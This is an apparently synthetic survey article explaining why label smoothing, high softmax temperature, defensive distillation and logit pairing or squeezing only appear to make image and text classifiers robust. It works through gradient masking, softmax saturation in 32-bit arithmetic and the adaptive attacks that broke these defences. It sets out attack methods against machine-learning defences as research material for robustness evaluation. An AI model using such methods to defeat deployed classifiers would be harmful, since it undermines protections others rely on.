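# Label smoothing, softmax temperature and logit penalties as sources of illusory adversarial robustness

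## Robust accuracy, gradient attacks and soft labels

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks whose last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that the prediction becomes wrong, although a person would still recognise the picture easily. Many papers study how to train networks that resist such inputs.

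Label smoothing, a high softmax temperature and penalties on large logits change only the training targets or the scale of the output, and they add almost no computation. Networks trained this way often keep much of their accuracy under a standard attack but lose most of it under a stronger one. This robustness is illusory because the adversarial examples exist but the weaker attack fails to find them.

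### Small perturbations and how attacks find them

An attacker who could repaint the whole image would always succeed, so researchers limit how much the attacker can change. The usual limit for images is the L-infinity bound ε, which prevents the attacker from changing any pixel by more than ε (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255 for pixel values from 0 to 1, which equals eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Papers write this bound as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on how they scale the pixels and round.

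Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal definition. For an image x of true class y that the network classifies correctly, x′ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k z_k(x') \neq y,\qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\qquad x'\in[0,1]^d,$$

where z_k is the logit of class k and d the number of pixel values. The prediction changes once one of the logit gaps, z_y − z_i, turns negative.

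A linear model is the easiest place to see why such small changes suffice, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its attack on that case. A linear score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n while ε stays fixed, so many invisible changes to the input add up to a large change in the score. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at ε = 8/255 the score shifts by about 96m.

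Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the weights, which gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The loss L measures how badly the prediction fits the label, so raising it tends to push the network towards an error. A single step that raised the loss, with ε = 0.25, gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% on the MNIST handwritten digits.

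FGSM trusts the gradient at one point for the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here η is the step size, and Π clips every pixel to within ε of its original value and into the valid range. The search usually starts from a random point inside the allowed region, and a restart repeats the search from another random point. PGD-20 is PGD with twenty steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed PGD as the strongest attack that uses only gradient information, and it became the standard test.

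They also made it the core of adversarial training, the defence that has held up best. At each training step an inner attack perturbs the current batch of images against the current network, and the weights are then updated to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The objective is to minimise the average, over images, of the maximum loss inside the ε-region. Goodfellow and colleagues had made the idea practical with FGSM, but Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM at large ε overfits to that one-step attack and stays defenceless against PGD. They trained their own CIFAR-10 model on PGD-7. Three years later Croce and Hein attacked about fifty published models, and the most robust were variations on this method. Its drawback is that every inner step needs its own backward pass through the network, so seven steps make training take roughly eight times as much computation.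 *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) recommended penalties on the logits partly because they need much less computation.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy, as papers report it, is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated ε. Researchers want to know the share for which no allowed perturbation causes an error. A successful attack proves that such a perturbation exists for that image, but when an attack fails, a better search might still find one. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes the result of any attack as an upper bound on this share, which may be arbitrarily loose. Only a mathematical proof about the network gives a lower bound.

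Stronger attacks lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after PGD-7 and 45.8% after PGD-20, with all attacks at ε = 8/255. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack, their fixed ensemble of four attacks, on a CIFAR-10 model from the same group and lowered its robust accuracy from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Drops of this size are normal for a network with real robustness. In rare cases, the upper bound from attacks nearly matches a verified lower bound. One MNIST model, trained to be easier to verify, has a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack.

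### The gradient an attack follows

The networks in question turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function and measure error with the cross-entropy loss. For K classes, with q_k the label's probability for class k,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},\qquad \ell = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k .$$

A one-hot label sets q to 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. A soft label spreads the probability over several classes. Since log p_k equals z_k minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and the q_k add up to 1, the loss becomes

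$$\ell = -\sum_{k} q_k z_k + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to z_k is p_k, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k .$$

The gradient with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the label. It always lies between −1 and 1. The attacker needs the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the chain rule supplies it:

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_{k} (p_k - q_k)\,\nabla_x z_k .$$

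With a one-hot label the coefficient of the true class is p_y − 1 and that of each wrong class is p_i. The coefficients sum to zero, and the formula therefore rearranges into a statement about logit gaps:

$$\nabla_x \ell = -\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_y - z_i).$$

A gradient attack raises the loss by shrinking the gaps between the correct class's logit and the other logits, with each gap weighted by the probability of its wrong class. Changing these probabilities, for example by rescaling the logits, can therefore change the direction in which the attack moves. Label smoothing, softmax temperature and logit penalties interfere with the attack in this way.

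### Soft labels, temperature and logit squeezing

Label smoothing comes from *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced it to improve ordinary accuracy and had no attacker in view. With a smoothing factor α, the label becomes

$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

For ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. The paper used the same α on the thousand classes of ImageNet, where it lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives 0.1 as the typical value.

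Some authors instead give the true class 1 − δ and share δ among the K − 1 wrong classes, δ/(K−1) each. Setting 1 − δ equal to 1 − α + α/K gives the conversion

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha (K-1)}{K}.$$

So on ten classes, α = 0.1 gives the same label as δ = 0.09. On a thousand classes, the difference between α and δ is negligible. The 2015 paper also uses ε for the smoothing factor, which is confusing because ε denotes the perturbation bound in the literature on attacks.

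The gradient of the loss with respect to logit k is p_k − q_k. Under a one-hot label, p_y stays below 1 while the logits are finite, so training keeps widening the gaps between the correct logit and the others. Under a smoothed label, the gradient is zero when the probabilities match the targets. In the ten-class example, every gap then equals log(0.91/0.01), about 4.5, and widening it further raises the loss. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared two networks, trained with and without label smoothing, and found that the gaps in the smoothed network clustered around the theoretical value, with fewer extremes.

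Temperature T divides all logits before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature preserves their order, so the prediction is the same at every temperature, but the probabilities change a great deal. If the true class's logit exceeds each of the other nine by 4.5, the true class has probability 0.91 at T = 1 and about 0.15 at T = 10, against 0.09 for each rival. Defensive distillation, the earliest defence in this family, relies on a high temperature during training.

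Logit squeezing acts on the logits directly. Kannan and colleagues describe it in words, as a penalty on the norm of the logits, and the corresponding training loss is

$$\ell + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cross-entropy term rewards large gaps and the penalty charges for them, so the network settles on smaller logits than it would otherwise have.

### What the attacker may choose

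All of these changes are part of the defender's training recipe, and the attacker doesn't have to adopt any of them. In the standard threat model, which is white-box, the attacker knows the network, its weights and the defence, and is restricted only by the bound ε. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to change the loss function wherever that helps to cause a misclassification. An attack fitted to a particular defence in this way is called adaptive, and they consider an evaluation that uses only non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

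The label used in the attacker's loss can determine whether a gradient attack works. Suppose a network has fitted the smoothed ten-class label exactly, with probability 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. If the attacker computes the loss with the same smoothed label, every coefficient p_k − q_k is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Near that point, PGD may make the network more confident in the right answer, because that also raises the smoothed loss. With the one-hot label, the coefficients are −0.09 for the true class and +0.01 for each of the others, so the attack can proceed.

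The attacker can likewise use any temperature, since dividing the logits by it doesn't change the prediction. The attacker can also drop the softmax and attack a logit gap directly, or target one wrong class at a time. AutoAttack does some of this automatically.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that nevertheless exist. Simply scaling up the logits can cause it. Multiplying the logits of the ten-class network by 10 increases the gaps from 4.5 to 45. The wrong classes then have probabilities of around 10⁻²⁰, p_y rounds to exactly 1, and, as Croce and Hein point out, finite-precision arithmetic can turn the whole input gradient into zeros. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still works when the gradient is small, but a zero leaves the pixel unchanged. The rescaled network makes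 the same mistakes on the same inputs as before. The shape of the loss can also cause masking. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images for networks with logit penalties and found many local maxima, where an attack can get stuck.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. Their attacks broke six of those completely and one in part. They also listed five warning signs:

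- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack is stuck.
- Black-box attacks, which do not use the network's gradients, beat white-box attacks. The commonest black-box test transfers adversarial examples from a separately trained network.
- An attack with no bound on the perturbation fails to bring accuracy to zero, although such an attacker could simply replace the image.
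- Random sampling within the allowed region finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

Carlini and colleagues describe a further sign, now in general use, which is that accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps. If doubling the number of steps changes accuracy by more than a little, the attack had not converged. The same test applies to restarts. Mosbach and colleagues attacked MNIST networks with PGD at ε = 0.3, starting with the default settings, then using a larger step and more steps, and finally 10,000 restarts. The accuracy of a network with logit squeezing fell from 70.6% to 39.0% to 5.0%. Under the same attacks, the accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell less, from 95.2% to 92.7% to 88.0%.

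*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a large gap in accuracy between one-step and multi-step attacks as suspicious, even when the multi-step attack is stronger, because the gradient at the original image then points in an unhelpful direction for the attack. High accuracy under FGSM and low accuracy under PGD is one example.

Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is robust. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. On a hundred ImageNet classes at ε = 2/255, the noise raised robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 65.4% to 70.3%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 62.7%, lower than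 without the noise.

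## Defensive distillation in 2016 and high-temperature training in 2025

Distillation began as a way to compress neural networks. A large teacher network labels the training images with its output probabilities, and a smaller student network learns to reproduce them. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) turned this into a defence by giving teacher and student the same architecture and training both at a high softmax temperature. The results looked excellent, but two other researchers broke the defence completely within a year. The same effect reappeared in 2025 under a different explanation.

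### The procedure and the reasons for it

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on one-hot labels, with the softmax at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the same training images, still at T, and store its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train the student on these soft labels at the same T.
4. Deploy the student at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues had two main reasons to expect robustness. One was that soft labels show how classes resemble each other. A badly written 7 might get a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, while a one-hot label forces the network to be certain. They argued that a student trained on soft labels would fit individual images less tightly and behave better on inputs near them. But they also noted that an ideal training procedure would make the student identical to the teacher, so any advantage has to come from the imperfections of real training.

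Their other reason concerned gradients. At temperature T, the derivative of an output probability with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x p_i = \frac{p_i}{T}\sum_j p_j\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_j).$$

If the logits stay fixed, a larger T makes this derivative smaller. Papernot and colleagues inferred that training at high temperature makes a network react little to small changes in the input. They expected the weights to preserve this property when T returned to 1, though they called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

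The argument is weak because it assumes fixed logits. The training loss depends on the logits only through z/T, so a network trained at T = 100 can reach the same loss as an ordinary one by making its logits 100 times larger. The logit gradients then grow by the same factor and cancel the 1/T in the formula. When the temperature is set back to 1, the network's logits are still about T times more sensitive to the pixels than an ordinary network's.

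### The reported success

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which uses derivatives of the network's outputs to choose a few pixels and changes them by a large amount. They used a targeted version, which tries to make the network predict a particular wrong class, and allowed it to alter at most 112 input values per image. For each dataset, they attacked 100 test images towards each of the nine wrong classes, making 900 attempts.

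On MNIST, the attack succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against an ordinary network and 0.45% against a student trained at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature tested. The attack still succeeded in 86% of attempts against an MNIST network trained on fixed soft labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The researchers credited distillation's advantage over fixed soft labels to the information about class similarity in the teacher's probabilities.

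*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) added a result for FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, distillation at temperature T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 88.03% to below 1.5%.

One measurement in the original paper already pointed to the real cause. Papernot and colleagues computed the average size of the gradient for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 images with distillation at T = 100. They took this to mean that distillation had made the network smoother, but they had run their computations in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

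### Saturation and 32-bit arithmetic

Carlini and Wagner (2016) refuted the defence the same month in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They re-implemented it on MNIST at T = 100 and found that the sum of the logits' absolute values (the L1 norm) averaged 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one, about 83 times as large.

Logits of this size saturate the softmax, giving one class practically all the probability. Suppose a ten-class network is trained at T = 100, and the correct logit, after division by 100, exceeds each of the others by 5. During training, the correct class has a probability of about 0.94 and each wrong class about 0.006. At deployment the logits are not divided by 100, so each gap is 500. Each wrong class then has a probability of about exp(−500), or 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. The same happens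 for any gap above roughly 103, because exp(−103) is about the smallest positive number the format can hold.

When every wrong-class probability is stored as zero, the input gradient is zero at every pixel, so FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged.

Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. Against a distilled network, the repaired attack reached its target class in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner cautioned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gave no sign that distillation had made the network harder to attack.

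### Why the attack on the logits also failed

Saturation explains why attacks that differentiate the softmax output failed, including the version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had used against their own defence. The original version of JSMA also failed on distilled networks, even though it differentiates the logits directly and a saturated softmax therefore can't hide its gradients.

The reason is how the attack chooses pixels. For each pair of pixels, it computes α, the change in the target class's logit, and β, the summed change in all other logits, and accepts the pair only if α is positive and β is negative. This weights every logit equally, although raising the lowest logit from −100 to −90 has no practical effect on the prediction and lowering the highest from 10 to 0 has a large one. In an example from Carlini and Wagner, the attack rejects a pixel that raises the target logit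 by 10 if it also raises the least likely class's logit by 15. They argued that distillation magnifies this flaw because it makes the logits T times larger.

That can only be part of the explanation. If every logit were exactly T times larger, α and β would both grow by a factor of T, their signs would stay the same, and the attack would choose the same pixels. The logits of a distilled network must therefore also differ from those of an ordinary one in their relative pattern. In either case, the attack failed because of its rule for selecting pixels, and the adversarial examples still existed.

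### Stronger attacks in August 2016

A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced three new attacks, which later papers call CW attacks. Each looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network predict a chosen class t, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

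The first term measures the size of the perturbation as the number of changed pixels (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2) or the largest change to any pixel (L-infinity). The second term compares the target's logit with the largest other logit, and it falls as the target's logit rises relative to the other. The constant c balances the two terms, and κ sets the margin the attacker wants between the two logits. Because the formula contains no softmax, saturation does not affect it.

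All three attacks succeeded in every attempt against networks distilled at T = 100, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The perturbations were somewhat larger than for ordinary networks. For randomly chosen target classes on CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60 and the average L-infinity distance from 0.013 to 0.023. Both L-infinity distances are below the usual bound of 8/255 (about 0.031).

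Carlini and Wagner then varied the training temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. The success rate of JSMA fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the average distance to the nearest adversarial example the L2 attack found had practically no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by transferring adversarial examples from an ordinary network to the distilled one. Examples that only just fooled the ordinary network often failed to transfer, but nearly all transferred at κ = 40, a setting that requires the ordinary network to favour the wrong class by a large margin. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough.

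FGSM continued to fail on distilled networks even after division by T, and Carlini and Wagner said they did not know why. This does not show that the defence works, because their other attacks found adversarial examples for every image.

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) acknowledged that the original method relied on gradient masking and was numerically unstable. Their replacement kept the temperature at 1 throughout and added an output class for suspicious inputs. They tested it only on MNIST, where it lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.41% to 97.28%. Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack could still evade it at some settings.

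### Targeted attacks and training without a teacher

Katzir and Elovici (2019) showed in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* that attacks much simpler than the CW attacks could defeat distillation, though the CW attacks had gained a reputation for being necessary. They reduced MNIST to two digits, distilled a small network at T = 30, and found that ordinary FGSM mostly failed while its targeted version worked.

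Untargeted and targeted attacks behave differently on a saturated network because the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus its label. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class y. In a saturated network p_y is 1 and the other probabilities are 0, so every logit gradient is zero. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen class t, using 1 as the label for t and 0 for the others. The logit gradient is then 0 − 1 = −1 for t and 1 − 0 = 1 for y, so the attack follows the full gradient of z_y − z_t.

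The experiment with two digits isolates the effect of finite-precision arithmetic. With classes 1 and 2 and an image of class 1, the untargeted attack moves along −p₂∇(z₁ − z₂) and the targeted attack along −p₁∇(z₁ − z₂). These vectors point in the same direction, and taking the sign removes their difference in length, so in exact arithmetic the two attacks would produce the same image. They differ only because the computer stores p₂ as zero.

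Carlini and Wagner had also used a targeted form of FGSM and reported gradients of zero. The software is a likely reason, because code that computes the softmax and then takes its logarithm loses the gradient once the target's probability rounds to zero, which code that combines the two operations avoids.

Katzir and Elovici concluded more broadly that blocking targeted attacks would make a network unable to learn, because training uses the same gradients. This doesn't follow, because a defence doesn't have to remove the gradient. Adversarial training leaves it in place and makes the network's gaps harder to close within ε.

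They also trained a single network without a teacher, using ordinary labels and a high temperature, and deployed it at T = 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it matched defensive distillation in accuracy and in resistance to the attacks. The apparent robustness therefore came from the temperature and did not depend on the class similarities in the teacher's soft labels.

### Resetting the temperature in text classifiers

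The same problem affects text classifiers, which attackers probe by swapping words or characters and watching how the output probabilities change. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested a film review classifier that had 17.82% accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words. They divided its logits by a very small temperature, which made it extremely confident without changing any of its predictions. Its accuracy under the same attack rose to 54.35%.

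The attacker then chose a new temperature by fitting the output probabilities to a labelled validation set, and ran the attack on the rescaled network. Accuracy returned to 17.82%. One published adversarial training method had accidentally produced the same overconfidence by normalising gradients during training. Its accuracy fell from 56.54% to 18.36% after the attacker reset the temperature.

Raina and colleagues also trained classifiers at T = 200 and reset the temperature before attacking them. Some of the gain remained. Accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83%, against 18.79% for a comparable network trained at T = 1, and accuracy under a character-level attack was 35.18%, against 21.11%. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by one point. Saturation can't explain the remaining gain if the reset worked, and Raina and colleagues consider it genuine. However, they chose the attacker's temperature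 to fit clean text and did not search for the one that lowers accuracy most, and they tested only four attacks at default settings. Like any accuracy measured under particular attacks, these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

### The 2025 result

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained image classifiers on one-hot labels at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then evaluated and attacked them at T = 1. Katzir and Elovici had tested the same procedure six years earlier. Xuan and colleagues presented the resulting robustness as a new discovery and did not cite the work on defensive distillation, although one of their two attacks was a CW attack, which Carlini and Wagner had developed to break defensive distillation.

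They trained a ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, from scratch, and fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on a much larger image collection. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with both attacks bounded by ε = 8/255.

| Training temperature | ResNet50, unaltered images | ResNet50, PGD-20 | ResNet50, CW | Transformer, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 | 0 |
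| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 | 89.07 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 | 97.10 |
| 50 | 94.92 | 93.04 | 36.13 | 97.75 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 | 97.87 |

At T = 100, PGD-20 lowers the accuracy of the ResNet50 by less than one percentage point. The adversarially trained baseline in the same paper keeps 42.63% accuracy under the same attack. However, at T = 100 the CW attack finds adversarial examples for more than half of the images on which PGD fails, so the CW results already contradict the robustness suggested by PGD.

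Even the 37.32% accuracy under CW is probably far too high. On the undefended network, trained at T = 1, PGD-20 finds an adversarial example for every image, but the CW attack, as Xuan and colleagues ran it, fails on 19.19% of them.

They attribute the robustness to the direction of the gradient. An untargeted attack gives most weight to the wrong class with the highest probability, which they call the error-prone class, and in effect moves towards it. They found that the distances between each image's internal representation and the weight vectors of the wrong classes become more equal as the training temperature rises. They argue that with no error-prone class, the gradient points towards all wrong classes at once and the attack can't find a good direction. They add that the gradient becomes small.

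They acknowledge that their networks do not resist targeted attacks. They also do not count an attack as "untargeted" if it selects a wrong class itself and optimises towards it. This excludes AutoAttack's FAB attack and its attack with the scale-invariant DLR loss. The definition of an adversarial example makes no such exception, and Carlini and Wagner had described an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every class.

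### Error-prone classes or saturation

Saturation explains the numbers better, although this argument is an inference from the published table. Suppose that the logits grow in proportion to the training temperature and that a typical logit gap, after division by T, is 5. At T = 10 the deployed network has a gap of 50. The wrong classes then have probabilities of around 10⁻²², which a 32-bit number can hold, and PGD can use the sign of the resulting gradient. At T = 30 the gap is 150, which exceeds the limit of 103, so the gradient is zero. The gap reaches the limit at a temperature of about 21, which is consistent with the rise in the ResNet50's accuracy under PGD from 0.56% at T = 10 to 91.09% at T = 30.

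The rest of the table fits too. As T rises further, images with smaller gaps cross the limit, which would produce the slow climb from 91.09% to 94.29%. The transformer makes the jump by T = 10, as it would if most of its gaps were above 10 after division, and large gaps are plausible for an extensively pretrained network. If the gradient is zero, PGD barely changes the image, so accuracy under attack should nearly match clean accuracy. For the ResNet50 at T = 100, these are 94.29% and 95.05%, respectively.

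The lack of an error-prone class can't easily produce such figures. When all wrong classes have equal weight, following the gradient still shrinks the average gap between the correct logit and the wrong ones. PGD recalculates the gradient after every step, so any wrong class that pulls ahead soon gets more weight. Deployment at T = 1 also enlarges the differences between wrong classes. Two wrong logits that differ by 0.05 after division by 100 differ by 5 at deployment, which gives the higher one about 150 times the weight of the other. A model trained at a high temperature should therefore have a dominant wrong class, unless the wrong-class probabilities have all rounded to zero.

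Xuan and colleagues wrote that, because they attacked at T = 1, "attack gradients are not attenuated". But when a network was trained at T = 100, attacking it at T = 1 causes the saturation. Rerunning PGD-20 with the logits divided by the training temperature could show which explanation is right. If saturation is the cause, accuracy should collapse. If the wrong classes' probabilities are instead too similar for the attack to find a direction, accuracy should stay high, because the division makes them even more similar.

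### High temperature inside adversarial training

Xuan and colleagues also added temperature to adversarial training, with the loss

$$\ell = \mathrm{CE}\big(z(x)/T,\,y\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(z(x'),\,y\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy after the softmax and x′ is the adversarial version of image x. The temperature affects only the term for the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 42.63% at T = 1 to 49.16% at T = 70, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. The trend is uneven, with 40.95% at T = 10 and 48.53% at T = 100.

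Saturation is a less likely cause here, because the adversarial term uses T = 1 and penalises large logits whenever the network gets an adversarial example wrong. A simpler possible cause is that a high temperature reduces the influence of unaltered images, since dividing the logits by T also divides the gradient of the first term by T. This brings the loss closer to the original method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains only on adversarial images. Their CIFAR-10 model, with a different architecture, had 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20, above the 42.63% baseline. Lowering the weight of the first term directly, while keeping T = 1, would show whether the temperature itself adds anything. Xuan and colleagues called these experiments preliminary and reported only PGD-20 results for them, not AutoAttack.

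## 2018: Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Training at a high temperature gives a network very large logits. In March 2018, Kannan and colleagues, then at Google Brain, proposed three penalties that instead make logits smaller or more alike. Two of them, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, need no adversarial examples during training, and they lost nearly all their apparent robustness within the year. The third, adversarial logit pairing, does need adversarial examples and kept a small gain in some tests.

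### The three penalties

Adversarial logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits of an image x and those of its adversarial version x̃. For a batch of m images, the loss is

$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)-z(\tilde x_i)\big\|_2^2,$$

where J is the adversarial training loss and λ the strength of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues recommended computing J on batches of half unaltered and half adversarial images, which preserved more accuracy on unaltered images than training on adversarial images alone. They reasoned that ordinary adversarial training teaches the network that a perturbed cat is a cat, but not that it resembles the particular cat picture it came from. The pairing term adds this information, and they hoped it would push the network towards features that small perturbations can't change.

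Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to random pairs of unaltered images, which usually belong to different classes:

$$J_{\text{clean}} + \frac{2\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\big\|z(x_i)-z(x_{i+m/2})\big\|_2^2 .$$

Kannan and colleagues included it only as a control, to see how much the pairing term contributed by itself, and were surprised that it seemed to work. A short calculation shows what it does. For two images drawn independently, the expected penalty is

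$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2^2 = 2\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|z(x)\|_2^2-\|\mathbb{E}\,z(x)\|_2^2\big),$$

which is twice the variance of the logits. Clean pairing therefore pulls every image's logits towards the average over all images. Kannan and colleagues suspected that it worked by keeping logits small, so they also tried penalising the size of the logits directly and called this logit squeezing.

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, write the squeezing penalty as (λ/2)‖z‖² and derive the logits that minimise the loss. The derivative for class k is p_k − q_k + λz_k, so at the minimum

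$$z_k = \frac{q_k-p_k}{\lambda}.$$

With ten classes, one-hot labels and λ = 0.5, the solution gives the correct class a probability of about 0.33 and a logit about 1.5 above those of the other classes. With label smoothing at α = 0.1, the logit gap is 4.5.

### The reported results

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD-40 from 93.2% to 96.4%. Logit squeezing reached 86.4% without adversarial examples in training. Both squeezing and clean logit pairing relied on Gaussian noise added to the training images, and the noise alone gave about 25% accuracy. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) later combined squeezing with noise on CIFAR-10 and proposed the combination as a replacement for adversarial training.

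The ImageNet result drew the most attention. Adversarial training had not yet worked at that scale, and Kannan and colleagues ran it on 53 machines for about six days. They measured accuracy under targeted attacks, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by making the network confuse two similar dog breeds. At ε = 16/255, their adversarially trained network classified 3.9% of images correctly, and adversarial logit pairing raised this to 27.9%. On MNIST and a dataset of house numbers, pairing had improved accuracy by only about three percentage points.

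The attacks on ImageNet used at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel by at most 20/255. PGD starts from a random point, which may leave a pixel up to 32/255 from the far end of its allowed range. The attacks therefore could not search the whole region that the threat model allowed.

### More steps against the ImageNet model

In July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100 reduced accuracy considerably. They then wrote their own PGD and ran it until it converged, for up to 1,000 steps. At ε = 16/255, with a random target class for each image, the network classified 98.6% of images as the target class and 0.6% correctly. An untargeted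 attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

They also plotted the loss around individual test images along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random vector of +1s and −1s. Around some images, logit pairing lowered the loss close to the input and made the loss surface bumpier. PGD needed more steps on this surface than on an ordinary network's, but it still found adversarial examples.

The released model departed from the recommended recipe by applying cross-entropy only to unaltered images, so adversarial examples affected training only through the pairing term. It also took small images of 64 × 64 pixels, according to *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the repository with the attack code. In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The 0.6% therefore does not directly test the 27.9%,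 but it does show that a paired network can look robust at 20 attack steps and have almost no robustness at 1,000. The published evaluation used only ten steps.

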